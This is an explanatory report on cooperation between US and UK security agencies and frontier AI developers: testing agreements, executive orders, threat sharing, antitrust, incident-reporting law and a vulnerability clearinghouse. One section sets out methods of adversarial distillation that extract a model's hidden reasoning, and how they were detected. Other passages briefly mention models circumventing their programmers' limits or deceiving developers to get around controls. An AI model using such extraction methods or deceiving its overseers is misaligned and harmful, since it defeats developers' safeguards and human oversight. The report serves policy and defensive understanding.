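# How national security agencies and AI developers work together on frontier AI

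## The organisations involved and what each needs from the others

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and most of the leading companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. A model that can draft a lawyer's letter can also find security holes in a bank's software, and it may contain a good deal of information about pathogens. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the offices that defend government networks therefore deal with these companies both as customers and as the people who will have to respond if someone misuses the models. Since 2023 the two sides have built up a patchwork of agreements, tests, contracts and committees. Nearly all of it is voluntary for the companies, a large part of it is secret, and several of the American bodies involved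 have changed their names or leaders since it began.

A model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, including someone who stole it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Most of them stop working once someone else has the weights. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Evaluators often want a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret information and separate from the public internet. Staff working on it cannot reach a chatbot in a company's ordinary cloud, so the company has to install a copy on the network.

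### What each side has that the other lacks

Developers have the models, the engineers who understand them, the computing power to run them at scale, and logs of what customers ask and what the models answer. A foreign hacking group's first clumsy attempts to use a model would show up in those logs, but an agency normally sees the logs only if the developer shares them voluntarily or under a court order.

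Government testers cannot match the developers' resources. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN's Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the American testing centre's staff "simply don't have the same amount of resources", whether in people or in computing power. The $10 million a year that the centre receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, is far less than a single frontier developer spends.

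Agencies have information, expertise and legal powers that a company cannot buy. They learn from intercepted communications which foreign groups are breaking into which firms, and how. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone writes it down, so an uncleared engineer cannot check a model's answer about a warhead, and nobody may lawfully tell the engineer the correct one. Microsoft tests its own models regularly, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told Gold that the government centre adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise". Agencies also grant security clearances, prosecute hackers and decide who may sell to the armed forces. Occasionally they compel a developer to restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the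 administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Each side also takes a risk by dealing with the other. The Congressional Research Service points out that a company that joins the government's review process may face more probing questions about its model's architecture, its training data and the results of its own attack tests. The government ends up with sensitive model details and threat data concentrated in federal systems, where they are an attractive target.

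Some work needs both government and industry. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the government's testing centre. The questions cover procedures that could be used for good or harm. Max Fenkell of Scale AI argued, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely circulated ones, meaning they score well because the tests are familiar.

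### The bodies and their legal standing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI industry's main point of contact with the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It cannot require anyone to hand over a model, but it signs voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The longer name in that title dates from autumn 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding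 Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

The centre's position is shaky. The Associated Press (AP) reported that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and standing. In October the centre released DualChem and a guide to handling incidents in AI training, so the AP's statement that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad if it means all research. In August, Congress began asking about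 a narrower and more important gap, the missing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Its members can take part in evaluations and give regular feedback on them. The taskforce has no authority over companies. It lets CAISI, a civilian centre with few cleared specialists, borrow them from agencies that have many.

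The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems. Since 2023, its AI Security Center (now the Super Intelligence Security Center) has worked with developers on the security of their models. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 also made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those that reach a classified threshold of cyber capability. The White House science office, NIST and others help build the tests, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) explains, but the NSA makes the formal finding. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. One consequence is that the public cannot check the threshold,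 although a company can ask where it lies.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but power companies, hospitals and AI developers mostly receive warnings, tools and advice from it.

The Pentagon matters chiefly as a customer, and its size gives it leverage. It sets terms through contracts and can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did to Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over permitted uses. The Department of Energy oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the contractor-run laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Scientists at these laboratories can lawfully judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

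Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' consent, and the two have tested models jointly. UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press figures.

Leading developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with no public authority. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Competitors otherwise have little reason to tell each other where their models are weak.

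### Chronology

- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which took its present name in February 2025.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which gained access to major new models before and after release.
- October 2024: President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the first presidential memorandum on AI and national security.
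- January 2025: President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, with a complaint about "censorship and regulations", which ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes.
- April 2026: Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of approved organisations only.
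- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on classified cyber benchmarks and voluntary early government access to models.
- 5 June 2026: he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies.
- 3 August 2026: the White House announced that the testing framework under the order was final, but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics nor a starting date, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported. It had still published nothing by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
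- 29 September 2026: six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Trump signed the order on the new terminology the same day, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

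The division of labour comes largely from National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers who would volunteer their models for testing. It also told the NSA's AI Security Center to develop classified tests of what models could do in cyber attacks, and gave the Energy Department the nuclear and radiological tests. Much of this outlasted Biden's administration. NIST still describes the centre, which has since been renamed twice, as industry's primary point of contact. NSPM-11 has replaced the memorandum and puts more weight on getting the best models to national security staff quickly. Trump's Executive Order 14409 made a larger change by having the NSA's director classify models, in addition to the agency's testing, and other parts of government act on the result.

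### Why Claude Mythos Preview changed official minds

For its first fifteen months, the second Trump administration treated AI mainly as a race with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". Then Anthropic announced a model it called "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, said it was not comfortable releasing it publicly, and briefed senior officials on what it could do. Governments, banks and utility companies were alarmed, and by early May the White House was considering a formal review process for new models, as Gold reported. According to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, from a minor news site, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about the cyber risk.

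Anthropic itself had judged its product to be "far ahead", but it was giving up sales to act on that judgement, which made its warning harder to dismiss as advertising. Officials were also already responsible for dealing with this kind of danger. Making a biological weapon requires a laboratory and some practical skill, whereas flaws in banking software already exist and an attacker needs only a connection to exploit them.

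The prospect that other developers would match Mythos seems to have mattered most. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and the administration at first tried to keep the model within a small circle, but experts soon concluded that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. Asking one company to restrict access to its model would not be enough if every leading developer is a few months from the same point. Defenders would need a head start on each new model, and the government would need to know which models qualify. Executive Order 14409 follows that logic by providing for early access, a threshold, and a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and repair flaws together.

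Besides Mythos, Klare cites as causes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and cases in which models circumvented the limits their programmers had set. He also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, who said in February, two months before Mythos appeared, that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". Mythos probably determined the order's timing and subject. The order does not impose licensing. Developers are free to stay out, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer does so or if the criteria for covered models prove too narrow.

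### Who does what

The lead agencies shown below for tasks under Executive Order 14409 come from a Congressional Research Service list. The row on incidents is based on ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

| Task | Who leads | Voluntary for companies? | How much is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats among developers | Frontier Model Forum | Yes, by agreement among members | The categories of information; little of the content |
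| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Yes | The order's instruction to create it |
| Unclassified evaluation of models | CAISI | Yes, by agreement with each developer | Some results; fewer since summer 2026 |
| Classified cyber benchmarks and the "covered" finding | NSA | Yes | The order's text; the threshold is secret |
| Early government access to covered models | NSA, with the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, CISA and the Pentagon | Yes | The order's text; the framework is unpublished |
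| Handling incidents in training and evaluation | CAISI, NSA and CISA | Yes | All ten recommended practices |
| Securing data centres and advanced AI technology | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence and NSA, under NSPM-11 | Largely | The general instruction |
| Running models on classified networks | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | A company may decline the contract, then owes what it signed | Mostly announcements of contracts |
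| Audits under the White House Accord | The signatory companies and their auditors | Yes | The text; no plan for monitoring |
| British testing | UK AISI | Yes | Selected results |

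## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities among developers

A way around one model's refusals may well work on a rival developer's model too. Warning that developer helps the public, but it also helps a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum started small, helping to notify researchers at its other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on hostile users. The agreement of March 2025 made such warnings a standing arrangement.

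### What the agreement covers

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed its information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. The agreement lets a company pass on a warning, but nothing the Forum has published suggests that a company must.

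Members may share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. A member might, for example, share the internet addresses that a hacking group has been using. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon, which a company might discover when testing a new model.

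Anything outside the three categories is out of scope, such as a biased hiring tool or a copyright complaint. Formal incident reports to a government are also separate and have their own triggers and deadlines.

The Frontier Model Forum also limits what a recipient may do with a warning. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, if Anthropic sends Microsoft a jailbreak, Microsoft may test it on its own models, generate examples to train models to resist it, adjust its monitoring, and add the attack to its incident response plans. Microsoft may not use the material to make a product more capable or to work out what Anthropic will sell next.

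The process for sending a report from one company to another is much less clear. The Forum says it has built "legal and technical infrastructure" for confidential exchange, and that only members receive the material. It does not explain in these accounts who at a company decides to send a report, how quickly this happens, whether the sender can stay anonymous, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules on use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The list of permitted uses has since clarified some of those details.

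### What members have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that a student and an attacker might both ask. Some of the resulting tools are too sensitive to publish, so the Forum wants to distribute them privately. The May brief adds that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

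In June, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the Forum had "successfully established" the sharing mechanism. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones.

Neither the update nor the testimony gives a count of shared items or names a flaw that one company fixed because another reported it. For now, the evidence that the arrangement works comes from the Forum itself, which its members fund. Meserole argued that channels should favour useful information over volume, which is a fair reason not to advertise a large number. But the Forum could publish how many reports led to a fix, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, without revealing any attack.

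Companies can also cooperate without the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released publicly. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain the restriction.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most others under the more lenient "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a warning about a jailbreak. But if several companies agreed to hold back their new models until they had fixed a dangerous flaw, a court could treat the agreement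 as a restriction of output, a classic antitrust offence.

Companies that share information about ordinary cyber attacks have had clearer protection from antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed it properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement covered technical material, such as attack signatures and defences, rather than prices, output, customers or plans. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of this kind from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act's wording already covers some AI safety research, though he wouldn't rely on it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the act doesn't cover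 the new risks. Congress has been renewing the act for short periods, and in February 2026 extended it only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Developers have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

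It's hard to tell how much of the companies' reluctance comes from the law and how much from rivalry. Just Security calls antitrust fear a central deterrent and says that employees of leading developers often cite it in private. Its contributors had an interest in the answer, since they had drafted a legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of a bill. Two officials quoted in Mondaq are less worried. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience in Washington that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big companies might use safety to keep smaller ones out.

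Informal reassurance from an official can't stop a lawsuit from a customer, a competitor or a state, and a formal opinion from either agency often takes months. Still, jailbreaks and technical indicators look much like the material the 2014 statement covered, and members have been exchanging them since the agreement began. The legal fear seems better founded for joint action, such as agreeing on release dates or cutting off the same customers together, which could look like a boycott.

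The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill from July 2026, would protect information sharing and some joint action. It covers six groups of risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a serious loss of human ability to oversee or switch off AI. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Companies planning to delay a release together would have to tell the Justice Department first, and the department could still ask a court to stop them. Google and the health sector's information-sharing centre support the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Whether existing law is good enough was still in dispute in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce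 put the question to contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

A useful warning often contains information its sender would rather keep secret. A report on a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a detailed jailbreak may reveal how a company's filters work. The agreement protects senders mainly by restricting how recipients can use the information, along with requiring confidentiality and keeping the number of recipients small. These protections probably work better for a jailbreak, which a recipient needs only for testing, than for news about a rival's next model, which the recipient's executives can't easily forget.

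Users' data is harder to deal with. A company tracking a hostile customer has account details, payment records and prompts, some of which may belong to innocent people. In describing its system, the Forum explains how the system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but not how members handle personal data. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Washington research institute FDD sees an antitrust risk as well if companies share large quantities of user data.

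One partial remedy is to share hashes of prompts, which Just Security reports was proposed by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the text. But changing one letter of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, so slightly reworded prompts won't match. The campaigns that led three of the companies to cooperate varied their prompts in this way.

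### A worked case: distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends thousands or millions of prompts to a strong "teacher" model, stores the answers, and trains a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Forum calls covert copying by outsiders "adversarial distillation", which often violates the teacher model's terms of use.

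The most valuable thing to copy is the teacher model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. Developers usually hide the full version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes several ways to extract it: asking the model to reason through a hard scientific problem in writing, giving it a draft of some reasoning to correct, or having it mark another model's answer and explain the mark. The student model can learn the teacher's coding skills this way while learning little of its safety training. Each of these requests also has an innocent use, so distillation is difficult to detect.

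In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models. The totals below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
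| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for about one per cent of the traffic. Across all the accounts the average comes to roughly 700 exchanges each, a number that a busy programmer could reach alone. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts:

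- Many prompts had nearly the same structure and aimed at the same narrow skill. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which is harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times.
- Accounts sent requests in step with each other and shared payment methods.
- Prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete.
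- When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic then linked the accounts to the developers through internet addresses and technical details of the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

A single company sees only part of such a campaign. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access through proxy services, which resell several American models through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another. Some of the traffic reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic can study the network's requests to Claude, but only OpenAI can see its requests to ChatGPT, and a cloud provider may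 hold account records that neither company has. In some cases Anthropic became more confident about who was responsible because industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

This cooperation became public in April, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* said that the three companies were using the Forum to share information on distillation attempts. The article carried a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, although FDD described the news as an announcement by the companies. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

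The cooperation looks narrower than the headlines suggested. Meserole told Congress, in remarks quoted by Just Security, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". By his description, the companies could compare signs of suspicious accounts but had not discussed working together to block the same networks. The Forum has not published any results, such as the number of networks closed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since said that Moonshot distilled another Anthropic model, Fable, to develop its Kimi K3. If he is right, the sharing failed to stop at least one large campaign.

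Estimates of the damage are weak. The Bloomberg report put the loss to American developers at billions of dollars of profit a year, based on one anonymous person's description of an estimate by US officials. It gave no calculation, so nobody outside can check the figure. Anthropic's numbers are first-hand, but they measure requests, and the three American companies had not shown how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying. Anthropic says the models' progress depends "in significant part" on copying, a claim it makes while arguing for export controls on chips.

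Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped to shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. UK AISI measured how long freely downloadable models take to match closed ones at cyber tasks, and found that the delay fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Both figures are consistent with the companies' account, but also with Chinese engineers simply getting better.

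### Banking and energy have done this for longer

Other industries have shared warnings since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The banking centre, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999 and has thousands of member firms, from international banks to small credit unions. The electricity centre, E-ISAC, is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Utilities share a lot of information with E-ISAC voluntarily, but binding standards require them to report certain cyber incidents to it.

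The Forum has six members and no equivalent duty. Its small size makes trust easier but worsens the antitrust problem, because what six direct competitors learn about each other's plans could affect the whole market. Shared information also takes more work to use. A bank can often load a malicious program's signature straight into its filters, but a developer that receives a jailbreak has to find out whether it works on its own models and, if it does, change a safeguard or retrain the model.

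The government's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security, modelled more closely on the older centres. It would let companies warn both each other and the government. According to FDD, a senior CISA official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for it. Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, which is a reason not to create a new centre, though the Forum runs one of those channels.

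### Criticisms and the Forum's answers

Members choose what to share. A company could withhold its most embarrassing flaw, or the capability that gives it a commercial lead, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The Forum argues that candour depends on trust, and that firms will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or loss of advantage, and even less if a private warning automatically becomes a report to a regulator. That is a good argument against punishing companies for what they share, but it doesn't explain why nobody independent checks whether they share enough. An auditor could inspect a sample of reports in confidence and publish only the conclusion. The Forum has not proposed this in its public accounts of the agreement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning a standards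 body modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but the industry would still be creating that body itself.

The other weakness is limited membership. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, doesn't belong to the Forum, and neither does any startup or smaller company, as Just Security notes. A jailbreak that six companies have fixed may therefore still work on other companies' models. The Forum says it started narrowly because its members are at the frontier and work most directly on the risks in question. In February it said it would begin a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. Three months later it was still "working to expand" the arrangement and named no company that had joined.

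## Telling the government about dangers and incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not cover government agencies. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners", so a developer that wants to warn the NSA or CISA has to use another route. The Forum's brief from that month distinguishes between voluntary information sharing, formal incident reporting and incident response. People often use these terms interchangeably, and the Forum worries that lawmakers who do so will write rules that suit none of the three.

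### Three channels

Information sharing doesn't require a particular event to trigger it and has no deadline. For example, a developer might tell an agency that a foreign hacking group is using its model to write phishing emails, and officials might respond with what they know about the group. The developer might also brief officials on a new capability or on early results from its own attack tests.

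A company's legal protection depends on what it shares. Besides its antitrust exemption, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits when they give the government technical signs of a cyberattack, and largely stops agencies from using that material to regulate them. The act doesn't obviously cover a finding that a model can help design a pathogen. A company that shares such a finding has to rely on whatever confidentiality terms it has negotiated with the agency.

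If the group goes on to steal the model's weights, the developer may have to file a formal incident report. The law sets which events must be reported, to which authority and by when. Information usually goes only from the company to the authority, which can use the report to investigate and can often penalise a company that fails to file. California exempts these reports from its public records law, but the state may pass them to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year.

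Incident response, the work of stopping the theft and repairing the damage, begins as soon as someone spots the problem. The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff lead it, often with outside forensic specialists, and government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum's brief describes no special protection for what an agency learns while it helps. That could make a company hesitate to involve one, because section 4 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI agents to break into computers. The section is aimed at criminals rather than developers whose agents act in ways they didn't intend, but a company's lawyers would probably want to read it before the company contacts the FBI.

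The Forum has two main worries about mandatory reports. If the definition of an incident is too broad, officials will receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. If the deadline is too short, companies will send unreliable reports because they won't yet know the cause. The first worry is a good reason to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. European regulators already use a fairly simple remedy for the second, which is a short first notice with the basic facts, followed by a full report once the company has investigated.

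### What the law requires

Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI incidents to be reported. Developers' main reporting duties come from two states and the European Union, and broader cybersecurity laws also cover some companies.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
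| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the act; in the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Duty since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
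| EU Cyber Resilience Act | National cyber response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first warning of an exploited flaw, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Reporting since September 2026 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | CISA | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Awaiting final rules |

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadlines. California's law covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only when these cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes thousands of medical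 records but injures nobody could fall outside all of these categories.

Developers that sign the voluntary European code of practice accept its deadlines as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, whose reporting duty is binding. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices, which must decide exactly when they "became aware" of an exploited flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) also mentions this difficulty.

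CISA has yet to issue final rules under the American cyber law, which dates from 2022. It missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported no sign that it had met the next target, September. The draft rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, by one security executive's estimate. These include many defence contractors, so the rules may cover a developer that sells to the Pentagon. Some of those contractors already have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon under their contracts.

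### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 set up a channel for reporting software flaws that nobody has exploited yet. It gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

One reason the Treasury is in charge of software flaws is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Gold Eagle's reports go through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA already uses to disclose flaws.

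A hypothetical case shows the intended sequence:

1. A bank uses an AI model to scan its payment software and finds a flaw in a free component that thousands of other organisations also use. Ideally, the clearinghouse has already told the bank who else is scanning that component.
2. The bank submits the flaw. Automated tools and analysts check that it's real and that nobody has reported it already.
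3. Engineers from industry and government judge how urgent it is. A flaw that lets an intruder shut down a water plant goes ahead of one that crashes a calendar.
4. The people who maintain the component write a fix, with help if they need it.
5. The clearinghouse tells organisations that use the component to install the fix, ideally before attackers learn about the flaw.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism.

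The first step in the order is to "deconflict", meaning to stop several teams from doing the same work. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said the aim was to avoid wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* explains why the duplication happens. Companies get the best results by letting a model attack a complete, running application, but most of the code in it comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. If twenty banks test twenty different applications, they may all find the same flaw in the same component, and an unpaid volunteer then gets twenty reports.

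Automated searches can find a large number of possible flaws. In October, OpenAI ran one on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the search found 2,300 possible flaws and could reproduce 1,700 of them. During the ten-day search, other contributors fixed more than 100 similar kernel flaws and were publicly discussing about 300 more.

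Gold Eagle may not reduce this duplication. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside Gold Eagle will scan what they like and report directly to the code's maintainers. OpenAI said it was working with the kernel's developers to report what it had found. Moussouris thought the government would be more successful at coordinating its own agencies' scans.

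Experts disagree about the value of having an outside team check reports of flaws. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, called the concern about unchecked reports "probably a bit outdated", because companies have become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. But Help Net Security cites a survey in which nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees closed or postponed reports without fully verifying them because they lacked time. An outside team would help them if it had enough analysts. Moussouris doubts that the Carnegie Mellon group has the money for enough analysts, and thinks reports could wait weeks or months.

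Gold Eagle looks most useful at the end of the process, when organisations install fixes. Agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can tell a small utility which of fifty fixes to install first. Lorenc, whose company runs its own clearinghouse, still considered this "a really important role for the government". Installation could be much faster. In an EU survey, 45 per cent of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems.

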